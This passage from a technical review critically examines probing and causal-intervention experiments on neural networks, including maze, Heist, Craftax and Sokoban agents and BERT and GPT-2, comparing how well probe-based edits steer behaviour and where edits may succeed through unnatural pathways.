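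The fourth step is necessary because a layer can hold several copies of the cheese's position, as Jiang found for the hidden state in small sequence models. But removing too many directions damages other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with different ways of removing a property. Iterative nullspace projection, the original method, took 779 projections to remove grammatical relations. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 8.74%, but the same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.67%. Mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, needed 41. Accuracy fell to 79.49%, compared with 93.98% after 41 random projections. Removing grammatical relations therefore did lower accuracy, an effect hidden by the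 wider damage from iterative nullspace projection.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last part. Accuracy recovered to 96.75% after mean projection but only to 87.06% after iterative nullspace projection, which had evidently removed other useful information. A cheese probe has two classes, so mean projection would remove a single direction, the difference between the average activations for the two sets of mazes. Mean projection is a good first choice for Bimpala. Removing all 16 of the probe's leading singular channel directions at every position would remove far too much, half of a layer with 32 channels.

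The experiment needs several controls. One is to remove random directions matched for variance. Jiang removed 200, matched to within 20%, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than any of them. Another is to apply the same edit when the cheese is on a different square, where it should make little difference. A third is to delete the cheese from the image, which gives an idea of how a mouse behaves with no information about the cheese. Without this last comparison, an agent that still solves 95% of mazes after the edit might not use the probe's direction, or might just be good at searching.

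Even a clear result from removal would be easier to interpret alongside an edit that changes the cheese's position in the network's representation. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two kinds of edit in BERT, using the choice between singular and plural verbs. They used separate validation probes, trained on data not used to design the edits, to measure completeness (whether the edit changed the target property as intended) and selectivity (whether it left another property alone). At every layer, edits that replaced the property's value were more reliable than edits that removed the property. For Bimpala, researchers could use validation probes to check that the walls and the mouse's position are still readable after the edit.

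*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a suitable method of resampling only the part of the activations that lies in the probe's subspace. Here, that part would come from a maze with cheese at (8, 14) and be inserted into the activations for a maze with the same walls but cheese elsewhere. This requires a second probe for the real cheese's square, because otherwise the later layers would receive activations that represent cheese in both places. If the mouse then walked to (8, 14), while equally large random edits left its route unchanged, this would be strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probe decodes.

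### Limits of the weight analysis

Oozeer and colleagues report that they struggled to interpret eigenfilters from the weights alone. The inputs that activate an eigenvector most strongly were usually uninformative too. A probe helps because it supplies a direction with a known label, but this limits the analysis to features a researcher thought to look for. Pearce and colleagues add that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. They expect the requirement that eigenvectors be at right angles to cause more trouble when many eigenvectors matter, and the cheese probe's top direction has many nonzero eigenvalues.

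Eigenfilters for different singular channel directions can overlap, so the same filter may appear several times under different names. Oozeer and colleagues mention this overlap but don't measure it. They also leave batch normalisation and dropout, both common in convolutional networks, for later work.

Their decomposition covers one layer at a time, and they leave interactions across layers to future work too. The difficulty grows quickly with depth. One gated layer multiplies pairs of inputs, and two in a row multiply up to four inputs together. The six in Bimpala's residual blocks would multiply up to 64, even without the max pooling in between, which can't be written as a sum of such products. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to a three-layer image classifier with about 85% accuracy, and reports that about 70% of the dimensions connecting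 its layers could be discarded without loss. For deeper networks, *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that the combined table of weights can be too large to write out, but splits into smaller tables, one for each layer.

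## A maze agent with several targets

An agent in Maze has one object to find, but in Heist, another Procgen game, it must also choose which object to go for next. Each level has a gem and up to three coloured keys, which open matching locks. When all three keys are present, the agent must collect the blue one, then the green, then the red before it can reach the gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026) summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis, supervised by Jonathan Shock, that looked for a representation of the current target inside such an agent. Probes decoded the target almost perfectly from the middle layers, and several edits redirected the agent. It is less clear whether the edits work through the process the agent normally uses to choose a target, a doubt that applies to many experiments of this kind.

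The agent is an IMPALA network with five convolutional layers instead of 15. The student trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels, because this smaller network didn't master the game when trained on the usual few hundred levels. The trained agent averaged a reward of 9.99 out of 10. Most of the results come from one of 60 saved checkpoints, and the details of individual channels change between checkpoints.

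### Reading the target and the direction of movement

The student trained linear probes for two features, the current target and the direction to move in. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The first four layers are convolutional and the last three are fully connected.

| Probe | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
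| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The student infers that the convolutional layers identify the target and that fc1 and fc2 then turn it into a direction. The target scores fit this better than the direction scores do. Direction accuracy rises only from 63.6% at conv3a to 67.3% at fc2, with a dip at conv4a. Most of the increase occurs by conv3a, in layers that should still be identifying the target if the inference is right.

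The high target scores also don't show that the network computes a target, because a linear probe could read the target from a layer that encodes only which keys remain. Let B, G and R be 1 if the blue, green or red key is still in the maze and 0 if it isn't. Give the blue key a value of 4B, the green key 2G, the red key R and the gem a constant 0.5. The next target always has the highest value, and all four values are linear in B, G and R. The keys are visible in the image, and the post reports no probe on the raw image for comparison.

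The scores for conv1a are puzzling because individual channels reportedly detect particular objects with over 90% accuracy (five channels for the blue key, five for the red key, three for the gem), yet the probe on the whole layer scores 20.0%. A linear probe can combine separate channels or put all its weight on one good channel, so on the same task it should do at least as well as that channel. This counts against the student's suggestion that the signals stay in separate channels until conv2a integrates them into something linearly readable.

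Suppose the four targets are equally common and one channel can be used to classify the target as "blue key" or "not blue key" with 90% accuracy. A whole-layer probe could use that channel to predict "blue key" in the first case and "green key" in the second. If the channel made no errors, the probe would be right whenever the target was the blue or green key, which is 50% of the time. The channel's errors could lower this by at most 10 percentage points, so the probe's accuracy would be at least 40%, twice the reported score.

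So either the whole-layer probe fitted badly or the tasks differ. A bad fit is plausible because the first layer usually has the largest grid, so its probe has the most weights. A probe that gets stuck on one answer scores around chance. The tasks might differ if "accuracy on blue keys" covers only the cases where the object is a blue key, since a detector that always outputs "blue key" would then score 100%.

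The fc3 scores raise the same suspicion. The agent draws its next move from the action probabilities computed at fc3. If the direction probe predicts that move, fc3 must contain the answer, and the 21.1% score reflects a weakness in the probe rather than information missing from the layer. The student instead attributes the collapse to the network compressing the information at fc3 into action probabilities and a value estimate.

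### Shared channels at different levels

The single-target agent that Mini and colleagues studied had channels dedicated to the cheese. To find out whether the Heist agent has a set of channels for each target, the student built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm and recorded a single run. At every step, they made four versions of the observation, with the blue key, green key, red key or gem at the end of the arm, and averaged each channel's activations over its grid.

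The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different activation levels. A hypothetical channel might average −3.0 with the blue key and −2.5 with the green key, with both activation curves rising and falling together as the agent walks. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. On this interpretation, the agent represents the target's identity through a channel's activation level rather than through which channel is active.

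The correlations are weaker support than they look. The four images at each step differ in only a few pixels, so any channel that responds mostly to the walls and the agent's position would give nearly parallel curves. The main finding is the difference in level between the curves, which makes the object decodable from a channel's average but doesn't show that later layers use that average to identify it.

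The network might also keep a separate signal for each object and spread these signals over the same channels. To check, the student trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. An autoencoder should assign separate signals to separate features. With four features per channel, the student found the same pattern as before. The features' activation levels changed with the target, and single features could redirect the agent towards several objects. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a.

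The autoencoder may have reconstructed the channels this well by copying them. It has four features per channel and needs only two to copy a channel, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. The copies would show the same levels as the originals. Only the penalty on using many features at once discourages copying, so the result depends on how strong that penalty was.

### Adding a constant to a whole layer

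If the level encodes the target, shifting the level should change the target. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. The edit adds the same number c to every activation in a layer:

h′ = h + c

Without the edit, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone to the gem. Setting c = +4.8 at conv4a sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and c = −5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The edited agent could still navigate, but at extreme values it more often failed to collect anything. Much smaller offsets worked at conv2a, where +0.30 sent it to the red key 75% of the time. The gem was easiest to select from conv1a, where the best offset sent the agent to it 50% of the time, compared with 3% at conv4a.

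The student's explanation comes from watching the channels over whole episodes. Activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go, and rise towards zero around each object once the agent has collected it. In one episode, the average of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The student suggests that a positive offset would therefore make the layer resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

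This fits the switch from blue to green, but it also predicts that larger offsets should select the red key and then the gem. At conv4a, the red key needs a negative offset instead. The student is unsure why, suggests "some kind of wraparound effect", and admits that it is hard to know in advance which value will select which object. That makes offset steering weaker evidence than the edit to channel 55 in the cheese agent, where the researchers could predict where the mouse should go from the square they chose. In the Heist agent, the student found the working values by trying a range of them. The post also doesn't describe a control using random edits of the same size.

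### Blanking out parts of the maze

A second intervention sets activations to zero in chosen regions without changing the maze. When the student did this to three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth in 100% of trials, whichever objects the zeroed arms held. By leaving channels out of the edit one at a time, the student found 13 of the 32 channels that were enough, when zeroed, to produce 100% avoidance. Leaving out one more could lower the rate by up to 25%.

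The student calls the mechanism spatial gating, meaning that negative activations mark the regions worth visiting and zeroing them removes the mark. The experiment shows that the agent relies on what the layer contains at those positions. But zeroing a region also deletes any information the layer holds about the keys and corridors there, and an agent with no information about three arms would presumably take the fourth. Painting over those arms in the image would give a useful comparison.

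A ReLU turns negative activations into zero. If one directly follows the layer, as it usually does in such networks, later layers receive the same zero whether the activation was −12.6 or −0.8. Zeroing a region would then work only by removing its positive activations. By contrast, an offset of +4.8 would raise every activation between −4.8 and 0 above zero, switching on units that are normally silent at that stage of the game.

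### The right behaviour through an unused pathway

The student raises the same worry in general terms, noting that offset steering may work reliably through a mechanism that the agent doesn't normally use. This risk was clearest in a test that set one channel to a chosen value at one position. Different values drew the agent to different objects, but most of the values that worked were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

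An edit can push activations outside their normal range even if every value it uses came from the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for most shapes that a set of activations can have, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. If an experimenter takes the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later computation ignores the change, but Grant, Han and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, because the expected behaviour may then appear for the wrong reason.

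*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that turns an input x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which is x. Only h₃ passes the input on, because h₁ varies but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Resampling along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third activation unchanged. If the current input is 1 and the other is 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit used the variation in the first activation to switch on the second. Replacing the input would give the same output, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

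Makelov and colleagues then found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. They used gradient descent to find a direction along which resampling would reverse the information about which name came first. They did this separately in an MLP layer, a block that the model's skip connection bypasses, and in the main stream of activations that all later layers read. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the edit.

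| What they resampled | MLP layer | Main stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that has no influence by itself eliminates most of the edit's effect, and replacing the whole layer's activations has no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three edits have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion and accept the residual-stream direction as a faithful representation.

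Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They apply the test in the table's second row to the tiny network's third activation, which everyone accepts as the real carrier. The component of that direction along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and resampling along this component gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third activation also fails the test.

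That result depends on leaving the vector at its short length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov's code does, moves the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, better than the accepted direction's 1.8. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the three activations swaps the directions' roles.

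The objections to the GPT-2 result are stronger. The edit in the MLP layer made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% in the main stream, and Wu and colleagues consider 4.2% a null result. They add that a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% effect. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so a component that shifts the odds halfway still matters. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got similar rates, 4% and 70%, so the two teams agree that the MLP layer contains little of this information. They disagree about whether a partial effect there would have misled anyone. Comparing the edit with replacing the whole layer is useful either way, because it reveals the problem without any decomposition.

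Checking whether the edited activations look normal is not enough. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off revealed which successful edits had depended on them. Two common measures of distance from normal activations did poorly at identifying those edits. On a task about pronouns, such an edit had a 21% to 46% chance of lying further from normal than a genuine success, compared with 50% for guessing.

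Liu and Chen got better results from a check on the later layers. They held each later unit within the range it has when the unedited model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the edited model's decision disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well when the hidden pathway pushed single units out of range (0.82 to 1.00 on the same scale), but not reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. Zeroing three arms of a maze could well produce such a combination, even though zero is an ordinary value for any one activation.

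It is uncertain how often the problem arises when no one has planted it. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the edits used directions that Liu and Chen had trained with the model's main signal excluded.

Two experiments would help test whether the offset in the Heist agent works through a natural mechanism. The first is to replace all of conv4a's activations with those from the same maze after the agent has taken the blue key, and see whether later layers respond as they do to the offset. The second is Liu and Chen's check, which holds the later units within the range they have when the agent normally heads for the green key. If the offset still sends the agent to the green key, the evidence for a natural mechanism is much stronger.

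### Probe vectors that failed to change an agent's goal

None of the Heist edits used a probe direction. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, also published as *Searching for Goals*, describes a failed attempt to edit an agent using one. The agent is a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It earns rewards for achievements such as making tools, and many achievements require others first. The researcher trained linear probes for four possible goals of the agent: the next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with.

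The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Adding the probe vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concludes that the agent does not linearly represent these goals.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Because the probes only matched the raw observation, their scores are no evidence of a goal representation, but the agent may still have one. The steering could have failed for several reasons. A probe for "will gather wood next" may have learned to detect a nearby tree, in which case adding its vector would at most suggest a tree that isn't there. A classifier's weights are also often a poor steering direction, as Sadeghi and Becker found in language models.

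Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. Copying only the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of the five million, back into the original agent made it do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. When given the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. The researcher reads this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general planner that could be directed at any goal. Even this reading may go too far, because the extra training could have created the behaviour rather than uncovered it. But the most-changed weights overlapped substantially across five training runs for each reward, so their location was not specific to one run.

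## Probing a Sokoban agent for its future moves and editing them

Adding probe vectors didn't redirect the Craftax agent, but similar edits worked much better in the puzzle game Sokoban. Linear probes predict how the Sokoban agent will walk and push boxes on each square of the board, and edits along the probe directions can make it take another route. Bush and colleagues ran such experiments at about the same time as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, who reported theirs in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The two teams' results agree fairly well for boxes but differ widely for the agent's movements.

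### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Both teams studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed this network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) to find out whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. "Model-free" means that no part of the agent is built to simulate the environment. A ConvLSTM layer has a memory, called its cell state, which it carries from one step to the next and updates with convolutions.

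The main agent in each study has three such layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. At each tick, every layer receives the encoded observation, and the third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. A 3 × 3 filter moves information only one square at a time, so each layer also receives the average and maximum of each of its channels over the whole board. After the third tick, the network computes the action from the third layer's output.

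Bush and colleagues probed the cell state, which has 32 numbers per square in each layer. They trained their agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Two features about the future

Bush and colleagues probed for two features of each square. The agent feature is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. The box feature is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both have five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

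Suppose the agent will push a box right from square A to square B, right again to square C, and then down onto a target at D. The box feature is "right" for A and B, "down" for C and "never" for D. Once the box has left A, the feature for A changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box off A.

Researchers can assign these labels only after an episode has ended, because they depend on what the agent did. This makes a high probe score more informative than it was for the cheese, which was visible in the image. The starting board still determines every label, because Sokoban has no randomness and the trained agent always takes its most probable action. If a small linear probe can read the labels from the activations, the network has already done most of the computation needed to predict them.

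### How much one square reveals

The probes were trained on about 107,000 steps of play and tested on about 26,000 steps from other levels. One kind uses only the 32 numbers at the square being predicted, and the other uses the 3 × 3 patch around it. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues list for each class.

| Feature and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
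|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent, 3 × 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box, 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square probe on the raw observation is a very weak baseline. A square can look only seven ways (wall, floor, box, and so on), so the probe can give at most seven different answers. It never correctly identified "up", "down" or "left" for either feature. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, but it still uses only nine squares, while the cell state at one square can reflect the whole board. Bush and colleagues also tried 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches, which helped the probes on the observation much more than the probes on the cell state.

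They also retrained the one-square probes on copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The scores rose mostly near the start of training and then improved slightly. Comparing these copies serves much the same purpose as comparing the trained agent with an untrained network.

Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores each square's features at that square's own position. This is mostly right, but neighbouring positions add some information. For boxes in layer 1, probing the larger patch raises the score from 0.87 to 0.94, closing about half of the gap to a perfect score.

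The agent's linearly readable plan is organised by place, not as a list of moves in order. Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe, but did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw observation. The plan resembles arrows drawn on a map, and where planned paths cross, the arrows alone don't show which path the agent will follow first.

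### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these features, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. In the agent-route levels, the agent can walk by either route to the region with the boxes. In the box-route levels, it can push one box to a target by either route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The team designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, for a total of 200 levels per type.

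The edit adds one-square probe vectors to the cell state of a single layer. At every step, it adds the vector for "never" at each square of the short route. At the start of the long route, it adds the vector for the direction that leads along it, until the agent or box has made that move. An edit succeeds if the agent solves the level by the long route. The controls were vectors from five randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length. The table shows success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across the random probes.

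| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent route, random probes | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box route, random probes | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The success rates of the five random probes average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of them is 69% or higher, so at least one random probe rerouted the agent in most levels. With only two routes available, any edit that keeps the agent off the short one will send it along the long one, whether or not the edit means "never" to the rest of the network. The 98.8% success rate for agent routes is therefore weaker evidence about what the probe directions represent than it appears. The box-route result in layer 3 is much stronger evidence, because random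 edits almost never worked there.

Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered success on both types of level, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's, which supports this reading. Weak edits changed little, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

Another set of 200 levels is harder to solve by accident. In each, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Unaided, the agent solves none of these levels because it pushes the near box straight onto its target, which blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues added the vector for the agent entering the corridor, the vector for pushing the near box out of the way, or both. With suitable layers and strengths, the agent then solved levels it had failed. An arbitrary disturbance might prevent the bad push,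 but the agent would still have to play the rest of the level correctly.

The vectors' effects differed between layers, which is hard to explain if they only disturbed the network in general. In layer 2, the vector for entering the corridor worked well, but the vector for pushing the box away did no better than random ones. In layer 3, the vector for pushing the box away was the more effective of the two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two plans either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

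### The smallest edit that reaches a chosen score

Adding a whole probe vector changes the score by the same amount wherever the activation starts. This can be far too much in one case and too little in another. Taufeeque and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that brings the probe's score up to a chosen value α. With h for the activation and p for the probe direction, they minimise

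|h′ − h|² subject to h′·p ≥ α

Any change to h has a part along p and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the edit longer without affecting the score, so the best edit has the form h′ = h + tp. Its score is

h′·p = h·p + t|p|²

If h·p is already at least α, the best t is zero. Otherwise t has to make up the shortfall exactly, so t = (α − h·p)/|p|². Both cases together give

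h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p)/|p|²

Take p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 8. The score starts at 3, so the shortfall is 5. Since |p|² = 25, t is 0.2 and

h′ = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.6, 0.8)

The new score is 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 8, as required, and the edit has length 1. Adding p instead would have given (4, 4), an edit of length 5 with a score of 28. If h had been (−10, 0), with a score of −30, adding p would have raised the score only to −5.

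For probes with several classes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other classes to zero, which can make the edit much larger. Suppose a second class has the direction q = (1, 0), so its score at (1.6, 0.8) is 1.6. Changing the point to (0, 0.8) brings this score to zero but also lowers the first class's score to 3.2. The point that meets both conditions is (0, 2), and reaching it from (1, 0) takes an edit of length 2.24.

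### Results on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for about two billion steps and tested it on Boxoban's hard levels, which Boxoban's creators selected because earlier trained agents had failed to solve them. Each probe takes 192 numbers per square as input, made up of 32 channels from the cell state and 32 from the output of each of the three layers. At sampled steps, the team edited the activations only at the square of the relevant box, target or agent, and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly.

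The average effect is the share of all edits that worked. Many edits failed because the agent wouldn't push a box into a position from which the box could never reach a target. To allow for this, the best-case effect counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. All figures are percentages.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
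| Direction of the next box push at each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move at each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The F1 scores pool the classes instead of averaging them, so they aren't directly comparable with Bush and colleagues' macro F1.

The best-case effect allows for impossible pushes, but it also raises the success rate by giving every edit three chances. For the box probe, if each direction worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work 87% of the time. For the agent probe, three chances at 7.1% could give at most 21.3%, and the reported figure is 20.7%. The average effect is therefore safer to compare across probes. The results table includes no random edits, so the small effects are hard to interpret.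 The 49.3% effect for boxes is still too large to dismiss, especially since the agent had reasons not to make many of the pushes.

### Why the agent probe worked in one study and not the other

The two studies' success rates of 98.8% and 7.1% do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments were very different. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route and repeated the edit throughout the episode. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and left the rest of the stored plan as it was. They suspect that the contradiction between the edited square and its neighbours is one reason the network malfunctions or returns to its old plan. Bush and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since their agent-route edits were much less effective without the "never" vectors.

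The effect of an edit also depends on the level. In a level built with two good routes, switching adds a few steps. At a random moment in a hard level, a different step may lead nowhere or ruin the solution. Taufeeque and colleagues tried their agent probe in a simple level with two equally good paths, where a single edit at the first step made the agent take the path they chose. Because the same probe steers the same network well in this setting, its low average can't mean that its direction has no influence.

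On many steps in the hard levels, the agent is pushing a box, and the plan for the box then determines where the agent goes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that the same network's channels for agent movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing anything. The agent-route levels test that situation, since the agent is walking to the boxes.

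The two studies may also have probed different features. Taufeeque and colleagues say they use the same features as Bush and colleagues, but they define the agent feature as the direction in which the agent leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues use the direction from which it enters. Bush and colleagues tried both and found the exit direction moderately harder to decode from one square. The probes also have different inputs, 32 numbers from one layer in one study and 192 from three layers in the other. A probe with more inputs can give weight to activations that correlate with the plan without causing the agent's behavior, and part of any edit made with that probe then goes into changing those activations.

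Finally, one success rate counts whole levels that the agent solved by the long route, while the other counts single actions. Random edits achieved about 30% on the level-based measure. Running both kinds of edit on both sets of levels with the same network would show how much of the difference comes from the edit and how much from the levels.

### Accurate probes and effective edits

In Taufeeque and colleagues' results, the next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent probe (74.2 against 72.3), but its edits have a smaller average effect (5.5% against 7.1%). The box-direction probe predicts only 12 points better than the next-box probe, but its edits work nine times as often. The next box may be decodable only because it follows from the pushes the network has planned, in which case editing it would not change those pushes.

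Higher probe scores also don't correspond to more successful edits across the layers of Bush and colleagues' agent. One-square box probes score 0.87 in both layer 1 and layer 3, but the box-route edits succeed 56.2% of the time in layer 1 and 80.6% in layer 3. Layer 2 has the best probe score, at 0.93, but its edits succeed 72.7% of the time. One plausible explanation is that later layers partly recompute the plan from the board and undo an early edit, while the network computes its action directly from layer 3.

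That explanation doesn't apply to every architecture. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC with nine layers and a single tick. Its box probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but box-route edits worked much better in layer 6. In an agent with 24 residual blocks and no memory, edits were very successful in the first block, although probes became more accurate in later ones. They suggest that this agent forms a plan early and then refines it, so an early edit changes the plan that later blocks refine. In both networks, choosing where to edit by probe accuracy alone would have been a mistake.

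A low causal score may mean that the network doesn't use the feature, or that the edit poorly imitated how the network represents a changed plan. The agent probe's success in the simple level suggests that poor imitation explains at least part of its low score on hard levels.

### Plans that improve with time

The decoded plans get better when the agent has more time. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks. In levels where the agent had to look down a corridor before making its first push, longer corridors required more time. It needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares respectively. One would expect this if the plan spreads along the corridor a few squares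 at a time.

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent often gives itself time to plan by walking in a circle early in a level, even though every step reduces its reward. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 averaged 51% at the start of these cycles, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere, and then improved faster (0.96 points per step against 0.60). Poor plans have more room to improve, so the faster improvement alone doesn't show that the circling has a purpose. More convincingly, making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles, and when the researchers trained agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

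### Whether the agent searches among plans

The teams agree that the network stores a plan that influences its actions, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues tracked the decoded arrows from tick to tick and saw several paths grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they met. Sometimes the arrows first ran through a corridor that the agent couldn't use, then switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to avoid it. They say the process resembles a parallel search in both directions.

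Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Under their stricter definition, a search has to generate several plans, evaluate their outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They saw plans change but found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time or attached a value to each. Probes could predict the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly from a whole layer (R² of 0.977 to 0.997), but the team thinks these probes were probably just counting the squares on the planned path. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

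This disagreement is partly about terminology, since a network that extends one plan and repairs it when it fails would fit Bush and colleagues' description but not Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. The evidence on both sides is also limited. Bush and colleagues rely on selected examples, most of them in levels they designed. The missing correlation with A* is evidence against an algorithm that examines positions one by one, but only weak evidence against a network that extends many paths in parallel.

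The probes are poorly suited to the question. A five-class probe predicts one class per square, and its training labels record only what the agent eventually did. If the network represented two alternative routes through the same square, the decoded map would show at most one of them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which shares several authors with the 2024 study, therefore examined the network's channels and weights directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues now describe a search that runs from both ends and can backtrack, much as Bush and colleagues had proposed.

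## Reading the Sokoban agent's plan from single channels, without probes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the Sokoban agent's planned moves from individual channels, without training a probe. Editing these channels redirects the agent at least as well as editing along a probe direction did. The channels also make the network's weights easier to interpret, since each filter connects one channel to another. The team used this to work out how the agent extends and abandons plans.

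### Labelling 96 channels by hand

The network is the DRC that the team probed in 2024. This time they inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state, 32 in each of three layers. The hidden state is each layer's output, which goes to the next layer and back into the same layer at the following tick.

| Group | What the activations mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
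| Agent movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction | 10 |
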